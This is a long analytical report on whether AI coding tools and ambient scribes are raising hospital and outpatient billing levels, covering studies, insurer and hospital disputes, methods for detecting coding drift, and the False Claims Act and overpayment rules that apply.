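Coding professionals object most strongly to using transfusions as the measure. Cheryl Ericson, a nurse and documentation specialist, explains the reporting rule in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*. A hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it required any one of clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. First-line care for heavy bleeding after birth is fluids and drugs that make the uterus contract, so a patient can qualify without receiving blood.

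*AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) quotes a similar reply from Keisha Downes, an executive at the health system Beth Israel Lahey Health: "A transfusion is one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold." Shawn Stack of HFMA adds in the group's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation.

They are right about the individual patient, but the test concerns the trend. Even if only one in five patients with this anemia needed a transfusion, three times as many equally severe cases would roughly triple transfusions. Because the rate stayed nearly flat, either the added cases are milder than the earlier ones or doctors have become more reluctant to transfuse. The first explanation fits Stack's account of conditions that hospitals used to overlook. It also means that a coded case of anemia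 is now less severe on average than in 2022, while the payment for it will assume the old average until someone recalculates the weights.

Ericson suggests that greater attention to maternal bleeding may have increased reporting, since the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced safety measures on it after a 2019 report. But national measures would not easily explain why coding tripled in one group of hospitals and barely changed in the other. She also concedes that some consulting firms have pushed the boundaries of acceptable coding and that some hospitals may report the diagnosis too often. She would not query a doctor about anemia in a surgical patient if the only evidence was routine blood count monitoring.

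According to the September analysis, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values." Software that scans laboratory results could easily find such cases. Under the reporting rule, a low value can support a diagnosis only if someone acted on it, for example by treating the patient or ordering further tests.

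The audit at the outlier system therefore points to a different fault from selection drift. A diagnosis that fails established clinical criteria is hard to defend, and an auditor can find it by reading the chart, as the plan's reviewers did. If the coder added the anemia diagnosis from a laboratory value, that was upcoding. If a doctor wrote the diagnosis in the chart, the coder may have followed the record correctly, and the fault lies in the diagnosis or in any software that suggested it to the doctor.

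D62 counts as a CC, but the HHS Office of Inspector General lists general anemia among the diagnoses that don't count as complications. If a record supported either description and the coder came to choose D62 more often, that would be selection drift, yet every claim could pass the audit. Wennberg and colleagues tracked only D62, but an analyst could look for this drift by counting all anemia codes in the same stays. If D62 rose and the others fell by the same amount, coders would be replacing the other codes with D62. If the total rose, they would be recording anemia in more patients.

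Blood test results would be a better measure than transfusions. If the average hemoglobin of patients with a D62 code rose toward normal as the code became more common, the added cases would be milder. If average hemoglobin stayed the same while transfusions per case fell, doctors would have changed how they treat the condition. Hospitals have these results, but insurers usually see only the claim.

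### The hospitals' reply, and the insurers' interest

The AHA attributes rising severity to sicker patients and to the move of simple cases to outpatient care. At the slower-growing hospitals, 51.2 of every 100 stays were complex in 2022. If 7.6 simple stays per 100 had moved to outpatient care, the complex share of the remaining stays would have risen to 55.4 percent, the share those hospitals reported in 2025, without any change in coding. For the same shift to explain the rise at the fastest-growing tenth, almost 22 of every 100 stays, all of them simple, would have had to move. It is hard to believe that these hospitals lost about 41 percent of their simple stays this way in under three years.

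An outpatient shift also can't account for most of the earlier growth, because moving simple cases elsewhere raises the share of complex stays but not their number. The inspectors found a 19 percent increase in the number of top-tier stays, and Crespin and colleagues measured their 41 percent increase per 1,000 residents.

The AHA cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients have become sicker, but heavier coding also raises that index. An aging population would be better evidence, because coding doesn't change a patient's age, but aging can't explain why anemia diagnoses tripled among women giving birth. The AHA also mentions changes in coding guidelines. These should affect all hospitals at about the same time, but the rise in anemia coding was concentrated in some of them.

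In a reply quoted by Bot Mutiny, it said the figures in the September analysis lacked the context needed to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told a conference in March that the truth about coding increases is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending for the same care, HFMA reported.

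The insurers pay these claims and would benefit if regulators or hospitals accepted lower severity. Their public statements also go further than the research. Wennberg and colleagues write that they did not set out to judge clinical appropriateness or hospitals' intent in specific situations, but Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* calls the pattern upcoding. It also says the extra anemia codes cost $22 million in one year, while the study gives that amount for its whole three-year period. The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, estimates the national effect at $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending, although the study examined only inpatient claims.

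The AHA has an interest too, since its members receive the payments. It points out that insurers describe their enrollees as sicker when this raises the insurers' payments, and that some insurers automatically reduce hospitals' claims. The complaint may be fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the anemia codes were right. An independent group with access to the claims could check both sides' figures, but none appears to have done so.

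### Linking the rise to AI

The claims do not show which hospitals used AI. Wennberg and colleagues infer a link from national surveys, vendors' announcements and the timing of the rise. In one late-2024 survey of 43 nonprofit health systems, 45 percent were testing or fully deploying autonomous coding. Digital Health Insights considers the link suggestive but not definitive.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant use of AI, but the fastest-growing tenth gained 4.6 points between the second quarters of 2022 and 2023 and 3.7 points over the following year. Its growth was already under way before early adopters, by the researchers' account, installed the new tools more widely, and it did not clearly speed up afterward.

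Vendors' marketing links specific products to higher payments more directly. Wennberg and colleagues list a case study in which SmarterDx, whose software searches records for missed diagnoses, claims to have found $11.3 million a year for McLaren Health Care. Ambience, which makes an ambient scribe, reported a 4 percent increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health. These claims suggest that AI tools can raise coded severity, but they don't establish whether the added diagnoses were correct or how much severity would have risen without the software.

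Installation dates would allow a much stronger test. An analyst could compare hospitals in the year before and the year after they installed a product with similar hospitals still waiting for it. The figures below are invented.

| Share of complex stays | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that installed the software | 48% | 53% | +5 points |
| Hospitals still waiting | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

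The difference of 3 points is the estimated effect of the software. The analyst would then check earlier years. If the first group had already been gaining 2 points a year more than the second, the estimate would fall to 1 point. The same subtraction for transfusions, intensive care and repeat operations would show whether treatment rose along with the codes.

The analyst would need to know when the hospital began using scribes, when it began using automated coders, and what else it changed that year. A hospital that buys coding software may hire documentation consultants at the same time, and the comparison would then include the consultants' effect in the estimate for the software. A chain that installs the software at one hospital after another would provide a better test, since a documentation campaign across the whole chain would also affect the hospitals that don't have the software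 yet.

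## Whether outpatient visit levels rise through fuller notes or higher code choice

Hospital claims don't include installation dates, but several health systems recorded when each doctor first got an ambient scribe for office visits. Researchers could therefore compare those doctors' billing before and after that date, and with the billing of colleagues who had no scribe. These are the best studies so far of how AI affects outpatient billing, but they cover note-taking software, which can raise billing without changing how anyone chooses codes.

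### From the conversation to the bill

A scribe drafts the note, the doctor edits and signs it, and then the doctor, a human coder or an automated coder chooses a visit level. Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways a scribe can raise revenue. A fuller note may show that a visit was complex or long enough for level 4 or 5. Scribes often suggest codes that the doctor might not have included. And doctors who spend less time on notes may see more patients.

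Fuller notes and higher code choice affect different terms in the earlier formula, H = c + m·q. If the note now mentions a second illness that the doctor treated, the visit may clearly merit level 4, which raises c. If the extra detail only makes a plain level 3 visit debatable, m rises. Suggested codes can change q, because a doctor may accept the higher of two defensible levels when the software proposes it. Seeing more patients leaves H unchanged unless the added patients are sicker or healthier than the rest. A study that compares doctors with and without a scribe measures the combined effect of all these changes.

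A scribe can also lower a visit's level. When a doctor bills by time, the minutes they spend writing the note on the day of the visit count toward the total. A scribe that saves those minutes could move a visit from level 4 to level 3.

### Designs that separate the links

The simplest design compares the same doctors before and after they get a scribe. It can't separate the scribe's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, including new rules and sicker patients.

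A difference-in-differences design measures the change among doctors who adopt a scribe and subtracts the change among doctors without one, as in the earlier example of hospitals waiting for coding software. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scribe. When doctors adopt on different dates, researchers usually fit a regression that adjusts for each doctor's usual level and for changes that affect all doctors in the same week.

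An event study helps check that assumption by estimating the gap between adopters and nonadopters separately for each week before and after the go-live date. If the gap was already widening before that date, the scribe did not start the rise. A jump in the first week suggests an immediate effect, while a slow climb may mean doctors are using the scribe for more visits. A software update reaches all users on one calendar date, however long they have had the scribe, so an event study would blur its effect. An analyst looking for drift should also plot adopters' results by calendar date.

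Staggered adoption can bias the regression, which partly compares new adopters with doctors who already have a scribe. If the effect grows with time, this comparison makes the estimate too low. The newer Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator compares new adopters only with doctors who do not have a scribe yet.

Self-selection is harder to fix. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study at Stanford, doctors decided visit by visit whether to use the scribe. If they had used it mainly for complicated patients, visits with a scribe would have had higher levels even with no effect from the software. Randomly choosing who gets the scribe first would solve this.

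None of these designs separates the effect of fuller notes from the effect of a change in code choice. An analyst can separate them only by having the same, unchanged coder recode notes from before and after adoption. Suppose a practice introduces scribes and a new version of its automated coder in the same year. The analyst selects similar patients from both periods and runs the old and new versions of the coder on both sets of notes. The invented figures below are the shares coded at level 4.

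| | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes from before the scribe** | 45% | 47% |
| **Notes drafted by the scribe** | 49% | 52% |

The total rise is 7 points. With the old coder, the fuller notes add 4 points, and switching to the new coder then adds 3. If the coder changes first, that switch adds 2 points and the fuller notes then add 5. One point therefore depends on both changes occurring together, perhaps because fuller notes contain more ambiguous cases that the new coder resolves in favor of the higher code. If doctors choose the codes themselves, a panel of blinded reviewers can act as the fixed coder. No published study of scribes and billing appears to have used this design.

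### Six health systems and a change of rules

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the analytics company Trilliant Health, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It measured the share of visits coded at levels 4 and 5 in 2018 and 2024.

| System | Established patients | Change (points) | New patients | Change (points) |
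|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% → 67.2% | +7.4 | 51.3% → 64.8% | +13.5 |
| B | 40.9% → 52.7% | +11.8 | 42.9% → 57.6% | +14.7 |
| C | 65.3% → 72.9% | +7.6 | 60.5% → 80.0% | +19.5 |
| D | 50.4% → 60.2% | +9.8 | 44.5% → 63.7% | +19.2 |
| E | 56.6% → 64.6% | +8.0 | 47.5% → 67.0% | +19.5 |
| F | 47.8% → 57.7% | +9.9 | 43.7% → 60.2% | +16.5 |

Trilliant Health puts the increase for new patients at 12 to 20 points, although its figures for the individual systems range from 13.5 to 19.5.

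The study has no comparison group, and much of the rise probably came before the scribes. The company says adoption accelerated only in the last two years or so. Its chief research officer, Allison Oakes, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems had adopted scribes at different times and that the study aimed for a "broad signal." The study does not match the billing data to each system's adoption date.

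An earlier analysis by the same company found that the share of established visits at level 4 in physician offices nationally rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023, or 1.3 points a year. In the six systems, the share at levels 4 and 5 combined rose by between 1.2 and 2.0 points a year. The comparison is rough because the measures differ slightly and the national figures include some practices with scribes, but it suggests that most of the rise in established-visit levels would have happened anyway.

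The official rules also changed during the period, in 2021. Before then, the visit level depended partly on how much of the patient's history and physical exam the doctor documented. The revision dropped this criterion and removed 99201, the lowest code for new patients. According to HLTH (2026), more visits now legitimately qualify for higher codes.

A comparison group would help separate the scribes' effect from that of the new rules, because the rules changed for everyone on the same day. Across the six systems, the share of established visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by about 9 points on average. If the share had risen by 7 points in similar systems without scribes, only 2 points could be attributed to the scribes. That estimate would still be wrong if the new rules affected the two groups differently, for example because one had more surgeons.

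Starting the study after the rule change also helps. Trilliant Health compared 2021 with 2024 by type of diagnosis and found that the high-level share for established patients rose in every category. It rose by 9.5 percentage points for mental and behavioral disorders and 2.1 for skin diseases. Among new patients with eye diseases, the share fell from 64.1 to 59.0 percent. A scribe may have more to add when a visit is mostly conversation, which would fit the larger increase for mental health than for skin. But doctors may also have taken several years to adjust to the new rules, with some specialties adjusting faster than others.

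Since the rule change, a longer account of the patient's history no longer raises the visit level directly. Text added by a scribe raises the level only if it changes the rating of the problems, the data or the risk, or supports a longer total time.

### The UCSF study

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, used adoption dates and a comparison group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They analyzed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, all under the new rules. Of these physicians, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes. UCSF did not require adopters to see more patients.

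The researchers measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to set fees. They used a difference-in-differences analysis and adjusted for factors such as visit length and the patient's insurer and other illnesses.

| Outcome | Difference for adopters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
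| Visits per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |

The extra RVUs are worth $3,044 per physician a year at 2025 Medicare rates. The share of claims that insurers denied did not differ between the groups. The event study showed no sign that adopters' RVUs were rising faster than the comparison group's before they got the scribe, and adopters' RVUs rose gradually afterward.

UCSF estimates gains of 5.8 percent in RVUs and 2.8 percent in visits. If the extra visits were typical, they would account for about half of the added RVUs, and higher billing per visit would account for the rest. The visit estimate is so imprecise that the extra visits could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the added RVUs.

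Holmgren and colleagues did not report visit levels, but the increase of 0.04 RVUs per visit can be roughly converted into a change in levels. At 2026 Medicare rates, a level 4 visit is worth 1.21 RVUs more than a level 3, so the increase equals moving about 3 in every 100 visits from level 3 to level 4. However, UCSF's percentages imply an average of only 1.1 RVUs per visit, while a level 3 visit has 2.85 in total. The count may therefore include only the clinician's work, which is worth 1.30 RVUs at level 3 and 1.92 at level 4. In that case, the increase equals moving 6 or 7 visits in 100, and $3,044 understates the added revenue. Some of the increase could also come from procedures.

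Physicians chose whether and when to adopt the scribe. A physician who planned to expand a practice might have adopted it for that reason, and an event study could not detect this if the expansion began at the same time. Holmgren and colleagues call for randomized studies and leave open whether the added RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

### Larger and randomized studies

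*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, is a larger study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, including 1,809 who adopted a scribe. Adopters delivered 0.49 more visits a week and brought in an estimated $167 more a month from office visits at Medicare rates. The study does not independently confirm the UCSF result, because UCSF was one of the five systems and supplied 552 of the adopters.

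Attending physicians, the group studied at UCSF, gained 0.24 visits a week, and the gain in primary care was 0.18. Neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits gained about one visit a week, while those who used it less showed no clear gain. Heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, so this pattern is only modest evidence that the scribe caused the increase.

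Rotenstein and colleagues had data on the share of visits at each level but combined them into revenue. They attribute the $167 revenue increase to extra visits, a shift toward levels 4 and 5, or both. Extra visits alone could explain it, since 0.49 extra visits a week is about two a month, and two level 3 visits pay $190 at 2026 rates. But the researchers write that every model except the one for visits held the number of visits constant. If that includes the revenue model, the $167 reflects what clinicians billed per visit, and is equivalent to moving 3 or 4 of every 100 visits from level 3 to level 4. Publishing the change at each level would show whether visits shifted to higher levels.

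Randomized trials avoid self-selection, but they have concentrated on doctors' time and well-being. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. The main outcome was time spent writing notes. Rotenstein and colleagues, apparently describing the same trial, report that one product cut this time by 9.5 percent and the other had no clear effect. Effects on billing may also vary between products, so an average across vendors could hide a large effect from one of them.

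A trial at the University of Wisconsin measured an outcome closer to coding, the accuracy of notes for diagnosis billing. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, researchers randomly divided 66 providers into three waves that received the scribe at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Accuracy improved, which supports the view that scribes fill gaps in the record, but a more accurate diagnosis does not necessarily change the visit level.

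The review *Large Language Models in Surgery* reports that a Massachusetts study found a 12.1 percent rise in financial productivity within 50 days, a much larger effect than the one at UCSF. But a human scribe reviewed and finalized each AI draft (I.M. Matters, 2025), so the result cannot show what the software would have achieved alone.

### Figures from vendors and health systems

Reports from vendors and their customers also tend to show larger gains, though vendors have a reason to publish their best results. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis published by Abridge, a scribe vendor, in which Riverside Health in Virginia saw an 11 percent rise in work RVUs and 14 percent more risk-score diagnoses per visit. They also cite a report by Northwestern Medicine and Microsoft, which sells the DAX scribe, that clinicians using DAX billed more high-level visits.

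*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, October 2026) reported a Peterson Health Technology Institute figure of $1,004 more revenue per provider per month at one health system. That is six times the five-site estimate and about four times UCSF's. One system's result is a poor guide to the average, especially if the systems with the largest gains are the most likely to share their figures.

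Insurers and health systems apparently agree in private that scribes are increasing coding intensity. Trang (2026), in STAT News, quotes Caroline Pearson, head of the Peterson institute, on a roundtable where investors, insurers and providers all considered this clear. Their agreement does not establish whether the cause is fuller notes or a different choice of codes.

### Earlier undercoding, or a higher choice

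Trilliant Health favors the undercoding explanation. It argues that doctors used to bill too low because they wrote incomplete notes, coded poorly or feared prosecution under the False Claims Act, the federal law against fraudulent billing, and that software that records everything and follows the rules would correct this. Oakes calls this explanation a "hunch" and says there is no hard evidence either way. She also says hospitals and health systems are Trilliant's main customers, which gives it a reason to prefer this explanation.

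Trilliant Health adds that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems. That may be a good argument against deliberate fraud, but code selection can drift without a conspiracy. If several systems use a product that suggests the higher of two defensible levels, their billing will rise together even though nobody intended it. The company also describes coding as largely deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with how often trained coders disagree about the same note.

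The size of the rise gives some evidence of its cause. If Florida's estimated undercoding rate of nearly 9 percent of primary care visits is typical, correcting it could easily account for a shift of 3 to 7 visits in 100, which is roughly the UCSF result. It could not account for increases of 13 to 20 points among new patients, but the 2021 rules probably explain part of those.

As with anemia coding at hospitals, catching up should raise visit levels most where they started lowest. The six systems roughly follow this pattern for established patients, with the largest gain at system B, which started lowest, and the smallest gains at A and C, which started highest. The pattern does not hold for new patients, since system C started highest and still gained 19.5 points.

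Better evidence would come from the visits themselves.

| Test | Result if undercoding was corrected | Result if coders now choose higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recode old visits billed at level 3 | Many clearly merited level 4 | Many could have been level 3 or 4 |
| A doctor and a scribe each write a note for the same visit | The scribe records relevant work that the doctor left out | Both notes support the same levels |
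| A fixed coder recodes notes from before and after | Codes rise if the old notes were incomplete | Codes stay about the same while billed levels rise |
| Reviewers look for visits billed too high | These become less common too | These do not become less common |

The first test is the most useful because it also covers doctors who wrote complete notes but billed low out of caution. The last test checks whether coding has become more accurate overall, since a more accurate coder should correct codes that were too high as well as those that were too low. Fuller notes and higher code choice may both raise visit levels at the same practice, so reviewers should report how many visits fit each explanation.

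An unchanged denial rate shows that insurers did not reject more claims, but not whether visit levels rose through fuller notes or higher code choice. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* quotes two Stanford researchers who conclude, in an editorial on the UCSF study, that scribes can raise productivity "without compromising billing integrity." But the record supports the new code under either explanation, so an insurer has no more reason to deny it in one case than in the other. Insurers also usually decide on a claim without reading the note, and some respond to a high level by paying for a lower one, which may not count as a denial.

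Office visits also have no obvious counterpart to the transfusions that analysts compared with hospital diagnoses. Oakes points out that a visit that once cost $100 might now cost $130 even though the treatment and the conversation are the same. They would be the same whether the old code was too low or the new one is the higher of two defensible codes.

### What the studies say about autonomous coders

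None of these studies measured an autonomous coder. Holmgren et al. and Rotenstein et al. classified clinicians by whether they had access to a scribe, and Trilliant Health chose health systems that had announced a scribe. Some scribes also suggest billing codes, but the UCSF paper does not report whether its two products did. The increase of 0.04 RVUs per visit therefore cannot be used to estimate how far an autonomous coder's choices might drift.

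A health system that plans to install both kinds of software could measure their effects separately by randomly assigning clinics to four groups.

| | Current coding | Autonomous coder |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors write the notes** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Scribe drafts the notes** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of the scribe, and comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of the coder. If visit levels in group 4 rose by more than those two effects combined, the autonomous coder would be choosing higher levels more often when it worked from a scribe's notes. The health system could still give every clinic both products at the end of the trial.

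## What operators, payers and regulators do with a signal

Few health systems will run a trial like that before they install an automated coder. Most will learn of a shift in coding from an alarm on a monitoring chart, after they have submitted the affected claims. The alarm shows the size and rough date of the shift but not its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. A health system should repair a data fault, accept a rise caused by sicker patients, and return money only where a code was wrong.

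### The order of enquiry

The operator should first save the current model, prompt, settings and logs, because the next update may overwrite them. The operator can then work through the possible causes, starting with those that are easy to check and could invalidate later tests.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Look for missing, duplicate and late claims | The rise disappears once the data are complete |
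| Case mix | Compare visits by service, age and reason for the visit | The level 4 share is flat within each group |
| Rule change | List the dates of new codes, guidelines and insurers' rules | Human coders elsewhere shifted on the same date |
| Notes | Have blinded reviewers recode old and new notes | They also code the new notes higher |
| Software version | Run the old and new versions on the same notes | The new version codes them higher |
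| Choice in ambiguous cases | Read the notes whose codes changed | The record supports both codes |

Running the software on stored notes won't reveal a lower confidence threshold, so the operator should also check whether the human coders' queue has shrunk.

Suppose the level 4 share at a practice with 100,000 visits a year has risen from 45 to 51 percent. No rule has changed. A faulty billing connection lost some level 3 claims, which explains 0.5 percentage points of the rise. Older patients explain 1 point, and reviewers attribute 1.5 points to fuller notes. The remaining 3 points are 3,000 visits a year, and the replay confirms that the new version adds about that many level 4 visits. Reviewers read a sample of the notes whose codes changed and find that a tenth clearly merited level 3. The practice therefore has about 300 miscoded visits and 2,700 that moved to level 4 through selection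 drift.

The older patients are a legitimate cause, but they account for only a sixth of the rise, so an operator should keep subtracting causes until chance could explain what is left. The work doesn't have to follow the order of the table. A replay may take an afternoon, while reviewers may need weeks to read the notes.

### Remedies

If a new version caused the shift, the operator can go back to the old one. That stops the drift at once, but it also brings back any errors the new version had fixed, and the old version may lack the current year's codes. The operator would also be assuming that the earlier choices were better, which the drift itself doesn't prove. The operator should keep the new version's codes out of later training data until someone has reviewed them.

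A written rule for the ambiguous cases addresses that question. Once the practice has settled cases like the disputed fracture, it can test the software against the rule on stored notes. The rule itself may change the level 4 share, so the operator should record its date and tell the insurers about it.

Human reviewers can keep code selection consistent while the practice writes the rule. At five minutes a visit, reviewing all 30,000 ambiguous visits would take 2,500 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Reviewers should choose a code before they see the software's suggestion.

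The operator can also hold the affected claims until it knows more. Holding two weeks of ambiguous visits would delay about 1,150 claims, or roughly $142,000 in payments at 2026 Medicare rates. A short hold is reasonable if the software may be miscoding clear cases, but harder to justify when every code is defensible. The operator also has to meet insurers' filing deadlines.

The practice owes back the $12,126 it was overpaid for the 300 miscoded visits. It should also look for visits coded too low and correct those claims where the insurer still accepts corrections.

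### Who should own the alarm

A revenue department will quickly notice a fall in visit levels but has little reason to investigate a rise, which looks like good performance. If that department is responsible for responding to drift alarms, the practice will correct downward drift within weeks but may leave upward drift alone for years. The same one-sided feedback can push an automated coder toward higher levels during retraining.

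The compliance office is a better owner of the signal than the revenue department, provided that compliance staff don't earn bonuses tied to revenue and can pause a release without the finance director's approval. The limits for a rise and a fall should be equally strict, and someone should write them down before the first alarm. A vendor that earns a share of the added revenue has the same conflict of interest as the revenue department and shouldn't close an enquiry.

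Compliance staff may have the opposite bias and prefer the lower code whenever there is doubt, because underbilling rarely leads to a lawsuit. Finance staff should therefore see the same charts and be able to ask for a review.

### The UCHealth settlement

In November 2024 the hospital system University of Colorado Health (UCHealth) agreed to pay $23 million to settle allegations about an automatic coding rule. The Justice Department alleged in *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado) that from November 2017 through March 2021, UCHealth's hospitals billed certain emergency visits under code 99285, the highest of five levels, if staff had checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there. The rule exempted stays of less than an hour.

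Under such a rule, a patient with a sprained ankle whom nurses checked four times in three hours would get the same code as a patient with a heart attack. The code level is supposed to reflect the hospital resources a visit used. The government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule did not reasonably reflect those resources when it billed Medicare and TRICARE, the military health program.

The Justice Department says the claims are "allegations only" and that there has been no finding of liability. UCHealth denied them and told CBS News, in *UCHealth settles federal fraud case for $23M*, that it settled to avoid potentially long and costly litigation. It also refused a Corporate Integrity Agreement, under which federal inspectors would have overseen its compliance. The inspectors responded by reserving the right to exclude UCHealth from federal health programs over the alleged conduct, according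 to HHS-OIG's *UCHealth Agrees To Pay $23M To Resolve Allegations Of Fraudulent Billing* (2024).

Timothy Sanders started the case in 2021 by suing on the government's behalf, and he received $3.91 million of the settlement. *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, identifies him as a certified coding specialist who worked at UCHealth. It reports allegations that coding staff had complained about the rule but failed to get it changed. CMS had also repeatedly identified UCHealth as a "high outlier" for 99285.

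This was an allegation of upcoding by a fixed rule, which is different from selection drift in a language model. A control chart whose baseline began after the rule was in place would have stayed flat, but comparison with other hospitals exposed the high rate. The case is also a warning that a practice can apply a written coding rule consistently to every visit and still be wrong if the rule measures something other than what the code is for.

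### Reckless disregard and the duty to repay

The settlement resolved claims under the False Claims Act. The act's main section, *False claims* in the U.S. Code, makes a person liable for knowingly presenting a false claim to the government or causing someone else to present one. "Knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true. The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud.

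An operator might show reckless disregard if it kept billing without checking after its charts and its own coders both pointed to wrong codes. An operator that checked carefully but missed a subtle fault would be negligent at most, which is not enough for liability.

The defendant pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. For the 300 miscoded visits, triple damages would be $36,378. If a court counted each claim as a violation, the penalties would add at least $1.5 million. A court can reduce the damages to twice the loss if the defendant reports everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and reports before any case or known investigation has begun.

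A provider can also break the law by keeping money it received through an honest mistake. The current Medicare regulation, *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (eCFR), gives a provider 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it, though hospitals may have until a related cost report is due. A provider has identified an overpayment when it knowingly receives or keeps one, and the regulation uses the False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly". The duty covers overpayments identified within six years of receipt. A provider may estimate the total from a statistical sample if it describes the method.

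CMS used to apply a stricter test, under which it expected providers to use "reasonable diligence" to find overpayments. A federal court ruled in a Medicare Advantage case that this standard imposed liability for mere negligence. CMS then changed the definition, as Holland & Knight's *Final Medicare Overpayment Rules a Mixed Bag for Providers* (2024) explains.

The regulation suits software faults fairly well because it allows for a single cause behind many overpayments. If a provider finds one overpayment and investigates in good faith whether the same cause produced others, the regulation suspends the deadline for up to 180 days from the first discovery. Morgan Lewis' *Tick Tock CMS Overpayment Refund Final Rule and Practical Implications* (2024) quotes CMS's example, which starts with one claim that a physician failed to document properly.

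Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Final Rules for Medicare Parts A and B Overpayments* (2024) objects that 180 days may be too short for a large health system to finish its investigation, and that the rule doesn't explain what to do if it takes longer. An operator that kept the old version of its coder could work faster by running both versions on every affected visit and having people read only the notes where the codes differ.

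### When every code is defensible

The other 2,700 visits are a harder problem. They brought in $109,134 a year, and the record supports both levels for each of them.

An overpayment is money the provider isn't entitled to, and a higher total doesn't by itself show that any payment was an overpayment. Liability under the False Claims Act likewise requires something false, or an obligation to pay that the defendant avoided. If the record and the rules support every code, the aggregate shift alone creates neither an overpayment nor False Claims Act liability. But if some of the codes turn out to be wrong, an ignored alarm could help show reckless disregard. The law firm Arnold & Porter considers outlier data possible evidence that a hospital knew its codes were inflated.

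It is less clear who decides whether a code was defensible. A court could read an ambiguous rule as requiring level 3, which would make the level 4 claims wrong. *Reasonable, but Wrong*, an older article in the *Columbia Law Review*, warned that defendants might exploit such ambiguity even if they had meant to defraud the government. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed that defense in a case against the SuperValu pharmacy chain. It held that courts should look at what the defendant believed when it submitted the claims, even if its lawyers later found a reasonable reading of the rule that would allow them.

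That test is hard to apply to an automated coder, which may have chosen the code without anyone at the practice forming a belief about it. An email in which a manager called the new level 4 codes too high would be strong evidence. Without one, a court would have to decide whether installing the software and not checking it was reckless or only careless. Statistical evidence also leaves a question open, because a replay can show that a new version moved 2,700 codes upward but not that any particular claim was false. No published decision appears to address a case based only on a shift among defensible codes.

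Monitoring creates legal risk for a hospital if it gives the hospital knowledge of a problem and nobody acts on the alarms. The hospital's lawyers might therefore see monitoring as dangerous, but switching it off to avoid finding problems could look like deliberate ignorance, which the act treats the same as knowledge. An operator is in a better position if it has a dated record of what it found, which rule it adopted and what it told the insurer.

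### Cigna's lower payments for high visit levels

Insurers have begun to respond with their own software. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported in November that health plans were using advanced statistics and AI to find codes they considered inflated. Aetna was in dispute with providers over its edits to claims for costly bundles of procedures, and UnitedHealthcare had announced a new way to reduce payments for some laboratory tests.

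Cigna's R49 policy, which took effect on October 1, 2025, covers level 4 and 5 codes for new patient visits, established patient visits and consultations. The policy, quoted in a letter from the AMA (2025), lets Cigna lower a code by one level when the "encounter criteria on the claim" do not support it. *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025) lists earache and sore throat among Cigna's examples of diagnoses that may not justify a high level.

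Cigna applies the policy to doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers, based on 12 months of claims. Pierce (2025) reported in *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* that Cigna told the Texas Medical Association more than 97 percent of providers would be unaffected. After five reductions, a doctor can ask to leave the program, and Cigna agrees if a review finds that the doctor billed at least 80 percent of the adjusted claims correctly. If that review covered only five claims, a doctor who bills correctly exactly 80 percent of the time would fail about one time in four.

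The main objection, as Cantrell of the AAFP explains, is that only the medical record shows the facts that determine a visit level. For example, a doctor may treat a sore throat and manage three chronic illnesses at the same visit.

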